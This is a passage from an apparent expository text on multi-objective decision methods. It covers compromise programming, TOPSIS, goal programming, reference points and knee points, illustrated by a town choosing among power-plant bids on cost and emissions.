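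In 1983 Steuer and Choo proposed adding a small multiple of the total weighted regret to the largest weighted regret, as *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) recounts. With a multiple of 0.001, the three plants score 0.6008, 0.6011 and 0.6012, and the council gets B. According to Gardiner and Steuer's *Unified interactive multiple objective programming* (1994), any positive multiple guarantees an efficient answer. They also describe a two-stage version, which first minimises the largest regret and then uses the total only to break ties. The two versions sometimes give slightly different answers for the same weights.

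The size of the added term is hard to choose, as the 2023 paper notes. With equal weights and the original seven plants, the town gets D if the multiple is below 0.5, C if it is between 0.5 and 1, and B if it is above 1. Raising the multiple therefore has much the same effect as lowering the exponent. A large multiple defeats the purpose of using the Chebyshev distance, and the effect of a tiny one may fall within the solver's tolerance. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) sets it to 0.001 for criteria normalised to run from 0 to 1, so that the choice still depends mainly on the largest regret, and leaves other values to a separate study.

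According to Büsing and colleagues, if the scores are whole numbers and the multiple is below 1/(kM), each frontier point is selected by some set of weights. For the town, this means any multiple below 0.0025. Zamani and Soleimani-damaneh show that a modified version of the method can generate every properly efficient solution if the analyst chooses suitable values for the weights and the extra parameter.

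In the 2026 engineering paper's formula, a larger weight on a criterion penalises regret on that criterion more. The paper warns that some authors use the inverse convention, in which a larger weight makes the rule more tolerant of regret. A council that copies weights between programs with different conventions could reverse its priorities.

### How hard the nearest option is to compute

For large discrete problems, finding the exact compromise solution may be infeasible, just like listing the frontier. Büsing and colleagues proved that the two are also equally hard to approximate.

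They first had to decide what an approximate compromise solution is. If some option attains the ideal point, the smallest distance is zero, and an answer within 10 per cent of zero must also be at distance zero. Approximating the distance would then be as hard as solving the problem exactly. So they add a constant, the length of the ideal vector itself, and approximate the sum

‖ideal‖ + ‖y − ideal‖.

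The constant doesn't affect which option is best, but it gives the approximation some room.

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the analyst has an approximate frontier with tolerance e, and y* is the true compromise solution. The approximate frontier contains some y with every score at most 1 + e times that of y*. Subtracting the ideal point from both sides gives y − ideal ≤ (1 + e)(y* − ideal) + e × ideal on every objective. Taking lengths gives ‖y − ideal‖ ≤ (1 + e)‖y* − ideal‖ + e‖ideal‖. Adding ‖ideal‖ to both sides then shows that ‖y − ideal‖ + ‖ideal‖ is at most 1 + e times the same sum for y*. The point on the approximate frontier nearest the ideal is at least as close as y, so it meets the same bound, and the analyst only has to find that point.

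The other direction uses the test of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, which finds either an option that meets a set of targets or a guarantee that no option beats them all by a factor of 1 + e. An algorithm can perform this test by minimising, to within a factor of 1 + e, the largest ratio of score to target. If the ratio it returns is at most 1, the option meets every target. If the ratio is higher, the true minimum is above 1/(1 + e), so no option beats all the targets by the required factor. This ratio measures distance from zero, but Büsing and colleagues extend the equivalence to distance from the ideal point.

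When the objectives are linear, an analyst can build an approximate frontier with any algorithm that always comes within a constant factor of the best answer to the single-objective problem. The frontier's approximation factor is that constant multiplied by the number of objectives.

### Six axioms that single out the Euclidean distance

Voorneveld and van den Nouweland asked which properties would force someone to use p = 2. They consider every problem whose feasible vectors form a nonempty, compact and convex set, and a rule that picks one vector from each set. Six conditions together leave only the Euclidean rule:

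1. *Pareto optimality.* The choice is efficient.
2. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If some options disappear, the ideal point stays the same and the chosen option is still available, the choice stays the same.
3. *Symmetry.* If exchanging the objectives' scores always turns a feasible vector into another feasible vector, the choice has equal scores on all objectives.
4. *Translation invariance.* Adding a constant to every option's score on one objective shifts the choice by that constant and does nothing else.
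5. *Projection.* If all efficient options tie on an objective, dropping that objective leaves the rest of the choice unchanged.
6. *Scaling.* This concerns a box that has the ideal point at one corner, with that corner cut off symmetrically. If the analyst stretches the axis of one objective by a factor s, the regret on that objective, relative to the others, becomes s times smaller.

The proof first moves the ideal point to zero, using translation invariance. If the ideal point is feasible, Pareto optimality selects it. Otherwise the argument runs as follows:

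1. Grow a ball around the ideal point until it touches the feasible set. It touches at one point, y, which is the Euclidean choice. Because the set is convex, the flat surface tangent to the ball at y has the whole feasible set on its far side.
2. Enclose the feasible set in a large box with the ideal point at its corner, and cut the corner off along this tangent surface. The cut box has the same ideal point as the feasible set.
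3. Stretch the axes until the cut is symmetric. Symmetry and Pareto optimality now force the choice to be the middle of the cut.
4. Undo the stretching. The scaling axiom determines the ratios between the regrets, and Pareto optimality puts the choice on the cut. Only y fits.
5. The feasible set is part of the cut box, has the same ideal point and contains y. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, y is also the choice from the feasible set.

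If y has zero regret on some objectives, the projection axiom removes those objectives first.

Many other distance rules satisfy the first five axioms, so the case for p = 2 depends on the scaling axiom. For an exponent p above 1, stretching one axis of the cut box by s divides the relative regret on that objective by s^(1/(p−1)). Stretching by 4 divides it by 4 under the Euclidean rule and by 2 when p = 3, and has no effect under the Chebyshev distance. Assuming this axiom is close to assuming that the exponent is 2. Voorneveld and van den Nouweland support it by pointing to similar proportionality conditions in bargaining theory, but it is hard to see why a council should want its choice to change with the units in exactly this way.

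The theorem also doesn't apply to the town's case, because the seven plants do not form a convex set. It concerns distances between the scores as given, and normalising them first brings in the nadir point, which does not appear in any of the axioms.

### Withdrawing a plant that nobody chose

A bid the council would never accept can still affect its choice, because the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives applies only if the ideal point stays the same. Plant E determines the ideal value for emissions, even though no version of the rule chose it with equal weights.

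Suppose E's bidder withdraws. The ideal point moves to (100, 29) and the nadir point to (145, 40).

| Plant | New regrets (cost, emissions) | Euclidean distance | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.22, 0.27 | **0.35** | **0.27** |
| C | 0.67, 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Euclidean rule switches from C to B, and the Chebyshev rule from D to B. Under both rules, removing a plant that the town was not going to build leads it to spend less and pollute more.

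The new ideal point is enough to cause this, even if the analyst keeps the old scale. B's regrets are then 0.10 and 0.15, while C's are 0.30 and 0.05, so B is nearer under both rules. A change of scale can also alter the choice when the ideal point stays the same. If E's bidder stays but raises the price from 200 to 300 million euros, the ideal point remains (100, 20), but the wider range halves every other plant's normalised cost. D, which is more expensive than the previous choice, then becomes the Euclidean choice, at a distance of 0.503 against 0.522 for C.

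A supporter of the rule could reply that E shows 20 kilotonnes is achievable, and that people often judge an outcome by what they could have had. That may describe regret well, but judging bids this way lets bidders manipulate the result. Under the Chebyshev rule, D's bidder wins only if somebody offers a plant like E, so it could ask a partner firm to submit one. A council can avoid this problem by fixing a price per kilotonne in advance, and an analyst can avoid it by measuring from a stated target, with a scale that doesn't depend on the bids.

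### Is the rule free of weights?

Applied papers often present the nearest option as a neutral choice. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses the Euclidean distance on normalised scores to decide which simulation to run next, and calls this "systematic and principled". Agada, Wang and Biswas (2026), in *CrystalMO-TuRBO*, fit one model of a crystal to both X-ray and neutron data. They want to avoid deciding how much each kind of data should count, and describe their method as finding a single answer "without relying on heuristic weighting during optimization".

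The method of Agada and colleagues uses weights in both phases. The first phase runs four searches with fixed weights of 0.15, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 on the X-ray objective, and the second uses 0.5. They then report the nondominated solution nearest the ideal point on normalised scores. In their experiments, this solution also has the smallest sum of the two normalised errors, so minimising a weighted sum with equal weights would select the same solution.

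The scale of each objective acts as a weight, even when nobody names one. Two analysts who normalise in the same way will get the same answer, but changing the scale can change the result. Multiplying one objective by s before measuring the distance has the same effect as multiplying its weight by sᵖ, as Neussel and Stein note. With p = 2, doubling the numbers on an objective quadruples its effective weight. The table shows what the Euclidean rule with no stated weights picks for the town on four scales.

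| Scale | Nearest plant |
|---|---|
| Cost in millions of euros, emissions in kilotonnes | B |
| Cost in millions of euros, emissions in tonnes | E |
| Normalised by the range on the frontier | C |
| Normalised by the range of all seven bids | B |

The last two rows differ only because the dominated plant G emits 44 kilotonnes. Including G widens the emissions range from 20 to 24 kilotonnes, which makes B slightly nearer the ideal than C, at 0.510 against 0.513.

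The exponent is a second hidden preference, because it sets how far a good result on one objective can make up for a poor one on another. Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization*, connect it with a standard family of utility functions in economics, which have a constant elasticity of substitution. This elasticity is a measure of how readily a consumer replaces one good with another as prices change. They call the two approaches in some sense dual, because compromise programming works with shortfalls from the ideal and their utility functions work with improvements on a fallback outcome.

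In 1974, Yu and Leitmann called the dependence on scale a defect and showed that each distance rule implicitly assumes a great deal about the decision-maker. They compared using such a rule to cutting off one's feet to fit a given pair of shoes. For any finite p, at every point, at least half of all directions lead to a worse outcome under the rule. A council that can only say that a kilotonne is worth between 1 and 8 million euros has settled much less than that.

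### Counting distance from the worst values as well

TOPSIS, the "technique for order preference by similarity to ideal solution", also rewards distance from a point that combines the worst values. For each option the analyst calculates d⁺, the Euclidean distance from the ideal point, and d⁻, the Euclidean distance from the worst point. The method ranks options by their relative closeness,

d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻),

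which is 1 at the ideal point and 0 at the worst one. With the town's nadir point as the worst point and equal weights, the figures are as follows.

| Plant | d⁺ | d⁻ | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.608 | 0.985 | **0.618** |
| C | 0.583 | 0.860 | 0.596 |
| D | 0.636 | 0.778 | 0.550 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |

C is nearer the ideal, but TOPSIS picks B because B is much further from the nadir point. Euclidean distance from the nadir point favours lopsided options, since squaring gives more weight to one large gain than to two moderate ones. Used alone, this distance would select A or E, which are furthest from the nadir point. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl warn that maximising the distance from the nadir point is likely to lead to the ends of the frontier, which are poor candidates for a compromise.

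They suggest maximising the smallest weighted gain over the nadir point instead. On the normalised scale with equal weights, an option's smallest gain is 1 minus its largest regret, so this rule selects D, as the Chebyshev rule does. The rule always returns a weakly efficient option. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl prove that the option is also efficient when there are two objectives and convexity assumptions hold, but show that this result does not extend to three objectives. In their example the nadir point is (1, 2, 1), and the options (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) both have a smallest gain of 1, so the rule may return (0, 1, 0), which is dominated.

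TOPSIS still selects B if E withdraws, but a change to a bid that nobody would accept can alter its choice. If E's price rises to 300 million euros, TOPSIS switches from B to C, which scores less than 0.0001 higher than D.

TOPSIS also does not settle which weights to use. *Multiobjective optimization-based design and dispatch of islanded, hybrid microgrids* (2026), a study of power systems for remote communities in sub-Saharan Africa, applies it under three sets of weights. The first weights every objective equally, and the second counts the cost of electricity four times as heavily. The third prioritises sustainability or reliability, depending on the size of the diesel generator. With the larger generator, electricity from the cost-priority design costs 0.195 dollars per kilowatt-hour. The design nearest the ideal point has a larger battery, and its electricity costs 0.217 dollars per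 kilowatt-hour, about 11 per cent more.

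## Targets: goal programming and reference points

A council may simply want a plant that costs no more than 150 million euros and emits no more than 35 kilotonnes a year, without caring how close it comes to an ideal that no bidder can reach. In *goal programming*, the decision-maker states a target for each objective, and the analyst picks the feasible option with the smallest total penalty for missing the targets.

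### Penalties for missing a target

Goal programming began as a way to estimate parameters from data when least squares was difficult or impossible to apply. In *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955) minimised the sum of absolute errors rather than squared errors, so that they could use linear programming. The name came from a book that Charnes and Cooper published in 1961, as they recount in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations* (1975).

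The analyst gives each objective i a target tᵢ and two nonnegative variables, nᵢ for the amount below the target and pᵢ for the amount above it:

fᵢ(x) + nᵢ − pᵢ = tᵢ.

The program then minimises a weighted sum of these deviations. With positive weights, nᵢ and pᵢ are never both positive at the optimum, because reducing both by the same amount would lower the sum and leave the equation true.

For cost and emissions, only the amount above the target is unwanted, so nᵢ gets a weight of zero. Other objectives need a penalty on both sides. For example, a park with a target of 200 deer can have too few or too many. The target can also be a range. Charnes and Cooper describe a model for the US Coast Guard's work against oil spills, in which the penalty stays the same when inspectors monitor between 20 and 40 per cent of oil transfers.

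Suppose the council's targets are 140 million euros and 27 kilotonnes, but no plant meets both. The council gives each plant one penalty point for each million over budget and w points for each kilotonne over the emissions target. C is 3 kilotonnes over and scores 3w. D is 5 million and 2 kilotonnes over and scores 5 + 2w. E is 60 million over and scores 60. The council chooses the plant with the lowest score, which is C if w is below 5, D if w is between 5 and 27.5, and E if w is higher. A weighted sum of the plain scores never selects C or D, but goal programming can because it gives B no credit for costing 30 million less than the target.

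The council can also put its goals in strict order, which Charnes and Cooper call pre-emptive weights. If the budget comes first, A, B, C and G all meet it, and the council chooses C, which misses the emissions target by the least. If emissions come first, it chooses E, the only plant that emits no more than 27 kilotonnes. Strict priorities work better with targets than without them because savings below the budget don't count, so several plants can tie on the first goal and the second goal can affect the choice. A third version of goal programming minimises the largest weighted deviation instead of the sum.

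### How the method picks a dominated plant

With the original targets of 150 million and 35 kilotonnes, B, C, D and F all have a penalty of zero, whatever the weights or priorities. The computer may therefore return any of the four, including F, which the other three dominate.

Penalising deviations on both sides of the targets makes this worse. F costs exactly 150 million and emits 1 kilotonne less than the target, so its normalised distance from the targets is 0.05, compared with 0.30 for D, the next nearest plant. An analyst who minimises plain distance therefore picks F and rejects B, C and D because they beat the targets by more.

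More ambitious targets do not always help. If the council asks for 90 million and 44 kilotonnes, no plant meets the budget, and A and G both exceed it by 10 million. They tie if only excesses count, and goal programming picks G if deviations in either direction count, although A is cleaner at the same price. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, give a similar example. The frontier is the straight line from (1, 2) to (2, 1), and the targets are (0, 3), which no option attains. For every standard version of goal programming and any nonnegative weights, (1, 3) is an optimal solution, but (1, 2) dominates it.

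### Satisficing

Goal programming closely matches Herbert Simon's theory of how people in organisations decide. In this theory, people learn what levels they can reasonably hope for, look for an option that reaches those levels, and stop when they find one, rather than maximising a utility function. This is called *satisficing*. If no option is good enough, they take one that comes as close as possible. Wierzbicki adds that people who reach their aspirations easily may raise them, but usually only for the next decision, and suspects that this reflects some inherent human laziness.

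The theory can justify the method, because the user may want only to meet the targets. Suppose a grant pays for any plant up to 150 million euros, the town cannot keep what it doesn't spend, and nobody cares about cutting emissions below 35 kilotonnes. The council is then indifferent between F and B. Lower scores are not better once the targets are met, so the usual argument against dominated options does not apply.

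A simple test is to offer the council B in place of F. A council that pays with its own money will choose B, which shows that its targets were levels it found acceptable, not everything it wanted. Goal programming therefore leaves out part of such a council's preferences.

Charnes and Cooper also defend the method on practical grounds. They designed it as a "work horse", strong and easy to use without skilled help. Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, argues against blaming the targets when the answer is dominated, because in a complex problem nobody can tell beforehand which targets are good.

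### Restoring efficiency

The analyst can check the answer afterwards with Benson's test for efficiency, which replaces F with B. But if the first calculation returns C or D, the test keeps that option because both are efficient. The council's choice of plant would then depend on which of four tied options the computer found first.

Zeleny's remedy is to allow only targets at or beyond the ideal point. Goal programming then becomes a search for a compromise solution, and the council can no longer set a realistic target, which was the method's attraction. Minimising the largest deviation can still return a dominated option when options tie. In one of Ogryczak's examples, where the options are pairs of whole numbers and the targets are (0, 0), the computer returned (5, 5), although (4, 5) was available and had the same largest deviation.

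Wierzbicki's remedy keeps the targets but changes what counts as close to them. If the targets are out of reach, the answer should be as near to them as possible. If they are attainable and efficient, the answer should match them. If some option beats them, the answer should beat them too. Wierzbicki (1980) explains this in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* with a boss who sets targets and staff who prepare plans. Good staff who find that they can exceed the targets do so, and they never propose a plan that they could improve on one criterion without making another worse.

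### The achievement function

In this approach the vector of targets is a *reference point*. For each option x, the analyst calculates the normalised excess over each target,

zᵢ(x) = (fᵢ(x) − tᵢ)/(nadirᵢ − idealᵢ),

which is negative when the option beats the target. The *achievement function* is the largest excess plus a small multiple e of their sum, and the analyst picks the option with the lowest value of

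max(z₁(x), …, zₖ(x)) + e × (z₁(x) + … + zₖ(x)),

where k is the number of objectives.

| Plant | Excess over (150, 35): cost, emissions | Largest | Excess over (140, 27): cost, emissions | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50, 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.40, 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B | −0.40, −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.30, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.20, −0.25 | **−0.20** | −0.10, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | −0.05, −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.05, 0.10 | **0.10** |
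| E | 0.50, −0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60, −0.35 | 0.60 |
| F | 0, −0.05 | 0 | 0.10, 0.35 | 0.35 |
| G | −0.50, 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.40, 0.85 | 0.85 |

With targets of (150, 35), the council gets C. Adding the small term with e = 0.01 changes the figures for C and B only slightly, to −0.2045 and −0.1555. With targets of (140, 27), the council gets D.

An option's score keeps improving after it meets its targets because the function uses excesses, which can be negative, rather than distances, which cannot go below zero. With the first targets, F scores 0, and every plant that beats both targets by a wider margin scores lower.

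On the plot of the plants, the quarter-plane below and to the left of the target (150, 35) contains B, C, D and F. Tightening both targets together, by 10 million euros for every 2 kilotonnes, removes F at once, D when the cost target reaches 145 million, B when the corner passes (135, 32), and finally C at (130, 31). For the target (140, 27), the quarter-plane is empty, so the targets have to be loosened at the same rate. The first plant to enter is D, when the corner reaches (150, 29).

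Moving the target along this diagonal therefore never changes the largest-excess ranking. The targets (150, 35), (140, 33) and (130, 31) all lead to C. A council that relaxes both targets by the same normalised amount will get the same plant. To get a different plant, it has to change one target relative to the other.

The slope of the diagonal depends on the scale, which still comes from the bids. If E's bidder raises its price to 300 million, the cost range doubles, and with targets of (150, 35) the council gets B instead of C. The council can prevent this by fixing the scale at the start, for example by treating an excess of 5 million euros as equal to an excess of 1 kilotonne. The withdrawal of a plant it did not choose then cannot change its choice.

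Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, considers it a mistake to equate choosing a scale with choosing weights. The scale does affect which plant a given target leads to, as E's price shows, but it matters less than a weight because a user who dislikes the answer can move the target.

Wierzbicki's 1998 report also describes a version that divides each excess by the gap between the target and the ideal value. Since (fᵢ − tᵢ)/(tᵢ − idealᵢ) equals (fᵢ − idealᵢ)/(tᵢ − idealᵢ) − 1, this version minimises a weighted Chebyshev distance from the ideal point. A target closer to the ideal value gives its objective a larger weight.

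### Efficiency and the bound on trade-offs

**Theorem 1.** For any targets and any e > 0, an option that minimises the achievement function is efficient.

No option dominates the minimiser. If one did, none of its excesses would be higher than the minimiser's and at least one would be lower. Its largest excess would be no higher and the sum of its excesses would be lower, so its total would be below the minimum, which is impossible. The proof does not assume convexity, and it holds whether or not the targets are attainable.

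As with the Chebyshev distance, minimising the largest excess alone guarantees only weak efficiency. With targets of (90, 44), A and G both have a largest excess of 0.10, and only the sum distinguishes them.

**Theorem 2.** With two objectives, no trade-off available from the minimiser is greater than 1 + 1/e in normalised units.

If an alternative is better by g on one objective and worse by l on the other, moving to it raises the largest excess by at most l and changes the sum by l − g. The achievement function therefore rises by at most l + e(l − g). The chosen solution minimises this function, so the move cannot lower it, and l + e(l − g) ≥ 0. This gives g ≤ (1 + 1/e) × l.

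For e = 0.01 the bound is 101, so in the town's units the method could miss a saving of up to 505 million euros per extra kilotonne. The bound is much looser than it needs to be for the listed plants, since no efficient plant offers a normalised trade-off above 4. With k > 2 objectives, Wierzbicki's bound of 1 + 1/e applies to moves that make only one objective worse. If several get worse together, the sum includes all their losses, and the bound under Geoffrion's definition of proper efficiency becomes k − 1 + 1/e.

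**Theorem 3.** With two objectives, every efficient option whose normalised trade-offs are all below 1 + 1/e is the answer for some target.

The option's own objective vector works as the target. All its excesses are then zero, so its total is zero. An alternative that loses l on one objective and gains g on the other would have a total of zero or less only if l + e(l − g) ≤ 0. That requires a trade-off g/l of at least 1 + 1/e, which no alternative offers. The council can therefore reach the unsupported plants C and D by setting the target to their scores. With k objectives instead of two, the multiplier e has to be smaller, because several gains can add up. If the option's trade-offs are at most M, any e below 1/((k − 1)M − 1) is small enough.

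A large multiplier e limits the council's choice, as it does when the analyst adds the sum to the Chebyshev distance. No target leads to D if e is above 0.5, or to C if e is above 1.

Wierzbicki (1980) interprets the third theorem as giving the boss full control. The staff may have its own views on how to measure closeness to the targets or divide a surplus, but the boss can still get any plan within the bound by changing the targets.

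### A session

Wierzbicki designed the method for repeated use. The 1979 paper contrasts it with asking a senior official to compare many pairs of alternatives, which the official may not have time to do. The paper also compares targets with a shopping list. Shoppers set out to buy milk, bread and a shirt, and a toy if there is money left, but few think about rates of substitution between bundles of goods.

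At the start of a session, the analyst shows the council the ideal point. The council states its targets, sees an efficient plant, and either accepts it or revises the targets.

| Round | Targets (million euros, kilotonnes) | Answer | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150, 35 | C (130, 30) | −0.20 |
| 2 | 140, 27 | D (145, 29) | 0.10 |
| 3 | 115, 30 | B (110, 32) | 0.10 |

In the first round, C beats both targets, so the council learns that it can set stricter ones. In the second round the value is positive, which means that no plant meets both targets. D misses them by 5 million euros and 2 kilotonnes. The council now knows that cutting emissions to 29 kilotonnes costs 145 million euros. If it thinks that is too much, it can lower its cost target to 115 million and relax its emissions target to 30 kilotonnes, which gives B.

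The analyst can offer more than one plant in each round. In Wierzbicki's procedure, the computer also shifts each target in turn by the distance between the reference point and the answer, and solves again each time. In the second round this distance is 0.11 on the normalised scale. Relaxing the cost target by this distance still gives D, but relaxing the emissions target by the same distance, about 2.2 kilotonnes, gives C. The council can then compare D with C, which costs 15 million less and emits 1 kilotonne more.

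The 1979 paper proves that the gap between target and answer shrinks to zero if the set of attainable scores is convex and each new target moves far enough towards the frontier within set limits. It does not prove that the final plant is the best one for the user. Wierzbicki thinks trying to prove this would confuse the issue, because the aim is a compromise in terms of goals, not utility. The method therefore does not show whether a council that stops at B would have preferred C, and it relies on the council to keep exploring.

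Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980), in *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, built an early computer version and tested it on a model of the forest sector with twenty objectives, two for each of ten time periods. Their program set e to zero, so it guaranteed only weakly efficient answers. They also proposed that when a new target shows that the user prefers one direction of change, later answers should be consistent with that preference. This assumes that the user's preferences are roughly linear in the region that matters. If the revealed preferences conflict, the program would drop the oldest ones, since users learn during the session.

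Twenty targets are a lot to set. Wierzbicki's 1998 report cites psychological studies that found people struggle to judge more than seven to nine outcomes together. The report recommends showing figures for successive years as a single curve, so that the user can draw a target curve and compare it with the model's answer.

The same report gives the example of designing a gear unit. The designer first set arbitrary targets for the unit's volume, the width of the wheel rim and the diameters of the two shafts, and asked the computer to match all of them. No design came close. With targets from a published design, the computer found a good match, but the result was not efficient, because the program penalised values below the targets as well as above them. When the designer relaxed the shaft targets and asked for the lowest volume and rim width, the computer improved both.

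### Two levels for each objective

A single target does not distinguish what the council hopes for from what it insists on, so later versions of the method use two levels. The *aspiration level* is a value the decision-maker would like to reach, and the *reservation level* is one the option should reach if at all possible. Negotiation theory also uses reservation levels, to mark the worst deal a party would accept.

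Ogryczak and Lahoda measure dissatisfaction with each objective on a scale that is 0 at the aspiration level and 1 at the reservation level. Dissatisfaction rises more steeply beyond the reservation level and falls more gently below the aspiration level. The analyst minimises the largest dissatisfaction and breaks ties by minimising the sum.

Suppose the council hopes for 110 million euros and 25 kilotonnes, with reservation levels of 150 million and 33 kilotonnes. B has a dissatisfaction of 0 for cost and 0.875 for emissions. C has 0.5 and 0.625, and D has 0.875 and 0.5. A, E, F and G each miss a reservation level. The council gets C, because its largest dissatisfaction, 0.625, is the smallest of the three. If the council lowers the reservation level for cost to 130 million, C's dissatisfaction for cost rises to 1, and the council gets B.

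The gap between the two levels replaces the range from ideal to nadir, so the bids no longer determine the scale. Eight kilotonnes count as much as 40 million euros in the first case and 20 million in the second. The council sets this exchange rate itself, perhaps without noticing.

### Reference points with goal-programming tools

Ogryczak showed that ordinary goal-programming software can carry out the reference point method with one unusual setting, a negative weight on the amount by which an option beats its target. The program minimises two things in strict order:

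1. the largest value of −vᵢnᵢ + wᵢpᵢ over all objectives;
2. the sum of −vᵢnᵢ + wᵢpᵢ over all objectives.

Here vᵢ and wᵢ are positive, so each unit below the target carries a reward of vᵢ and each unit above it carries a penalty of wᵢ. For plant C and the targets (150, 35), the normalised amounts below target are 0.20 and 0.25, so with weights of 1 the largest value is −0.20, as before.

The chosen option is always efficient, because any option that dominated it would have no higher value on any objective and a lower sum. The strict order also guarantees that if some option meets every target, the chosen one does too, because the largest value is positive only for options that miss a target. With the single formula, a large gain on one objective could outweigh a tiny miss on another, because the formula adds a small multiple of the sum.

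The program has to prevent nᵢ and pᵢ from both being positive, since the solver could otherwise reduce the total penalty without improving the solution. Ogryczak proves that this requires no extra constraint if vᵢ is smaller than wᵢ, because raising both variables by one unit then increases the penalty by wᵢ − vᵢ. A linear problem therefore remains linear, and a business user can solve it with a spreadsheet. Ogryczak and Lahoda extend the method to aspiration and reservation levels by splitting pᵢ into a part between the two levels and a part beyond the reservation level.

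Ogryczak compared the versions on a small problem with two objectives and eight pairs of targets. The standard programs penalised deviations on both sides of the target, with a slightly lower weight below it.

| Version | Dominated answers out of 8, continuous options | Dominated answers out of 8, whole-number options |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of deviations | 3 | 4 |
| Largest deviation | 3 | 6 |
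| Reference point version | 0 | 0 |

The largest-deviation version failed in six whole-number cases. In three of them, an efficient option tied with a dominated one for the optimum, and the software returned the dominated one. Ogryczak got the same results with other software packages.

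## Knee points, bargaining solutions and worst-case rules

Prices, limits and targets all have to come from the council. Several other rules, like the distance rules, let an analyst pick a plant from the scores alone. Some choose a plant at a bend in the frontier. Others treat the objectives like people with competing claims and choose a fair settlement between them.

### Where the frontier bends

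On the plot of the plants, the frontier bends sharply at B. Removing a kilotonne costs 1.25 million euros between A and B and 10 million between B and C. Engineers call such a point a *knee*, usually described as a point where a small improvement in any objective makes at least one other much worse. B fits this description on the normalised scale, where moving from B to A improves cost by 0.1 but worsens emissions by 0.4, and moving from B to C improves emissions by 0.1 but worsens cost by 0.2.

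No point on a smooth frontier fits the description for very small moves. If a small step in one direction loses four units for each unit gained, the reverse step gains four for each unit lost. Analysts therefore need a definition they can measure, and the best-known one comes from Das (1999). *Evolving Neural Solvers for Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) restates it. The definition uses the line through the best options on each objective, or the plane if there are three objectives. The knee is the efficient option farthest from this line or plane on the side of lower scores.

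For the town, the line runs from A to E. B lies 6 kilotonnes below it, C 4 and D 2, so B is the knee.

**Theorem.** With two normalised objectives, the option farthest below the line is the one with the lowest sum of normalised scores.

The extremes are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the line is y₁ + y₂ = 1. An option with scores (y₁, y₂) lies a distance of (1 − y₁ − y₂)/√2 below the line, so the option furthest below it is the one with the smallest y₁ + y₂.

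The knee rule is therefore a weighted sum with equal weights, so it can only return supported plants. In the original units the line is cost + 5 × emissions = 300, which means a kilotonne of emissions counts the same as 5 million euros of cost. Aneja and Nair's search for supported plants begins with the same step.

Recording emissions in tonnes doesn't change which plant is farthest below the line, but a change in E's bid can. The implied price is E's cost minus 100 million euros, divided by 20 kilotonnes, so if E's bidder asked for 350 million euros, the price would be 12.5 million per kilotonne and the knee would be C. If the frontier bulges towards the upper right, every option between the extremes lies above the line, and the rule returns one of the extremes.

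With more objectives, the knee weights are those under which all the extreme options have the same weighted total. An analyst finds them by solving a set of linear equations, one for each objective. Jia and colleagues train neural networks to plan delivery routes with several objectives. They train their first network at the knee weights, then adapt it step by step to more uneven ones.

### Other definitions of a knee

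Giovannelli, Raimundo and Vicente (2025), in *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions*, review the alternative definitions of a knee and find that no quantitative definition is widely accepted. The table applies the main definitions to the town's normalised scores.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below the line from A to E | 0 | **0.21** | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0 |
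| Bend between the lines to A and E | – | **42°** | 23° | 11° | – |
| Bend between the lines to the two neighbours | – | **49°** | 8° | −21° | – |
| Share of weights for which the plant has the lowest sum | 20% | **40%** | 0 | 0 | **40%** |
| Average loss if the plant withdrew | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | **0.097** |
| Largest trade-off available (smallest is best) | 4 | **0.67** | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The two angles measure how sharply the frontier turns at a plant. The bend towards the extremes reflects the shape of the whole frontier, while the bend towards the neighbours reflects only its shape nearby. Some analysts accept a knee only if the bend exceeds a threshold they set. With a threshold of 45 degrees, B would be a knee under the second measure but not the first.

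The next two measures assume that the decision-maker's weights are unknown and equally likely to take any value. The first counts how often each plant has the best weighted total, and B and E tie. The second is how much worse the best weighted total would be, on average, if the plant were not available. E scores highest on this measure by a wide margin, because a council that cares mainly about emissions has no close substitute for it. If the analyst excludes the extremes, B scores highest.

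Giovannelli and colleagues object that most methods return a point in the middle of the frontier whether or not the trade-off changes much there. For the disc of radius 1, for example, the point farthest below the line between the frontier's extremes is (0.29, 0.29). Moving 10 degrees along the arc from there gains 0.112 on one objective and loses 0.134 on the other, which is not a large deterioration.

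Their own method looks for the point where the largest local trade-off is smallest, using a version of Geoffrion's bound. It needs first and second derivatives, so it doesn't apply directly to a list of plants, but the last row of the table shows the same idea. It can place a knee near an extreme if the trade-offs are best balanced there, and it may find several local knees.

This approach also depends on an exchange rate. For two objectives and a smooth convex frontier, the trade-offs in opposite directions are reciprocals, so the larger one is smallest where both equal 1, apart from the effect of a small regularising term in the formula. That point also has the lowest equal-weight sum. The result depends on the units. In millions of euros and kilotonnes, plant A has the smallest worst trade-off, at 0.8 against B's 1.25.

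### Three objectives and negative weights

With three or more objectives, the plane through the extremes can tilt so far that one of the knee weights is negative. Suppose the normalised scores of the three extreme options are

(0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0).

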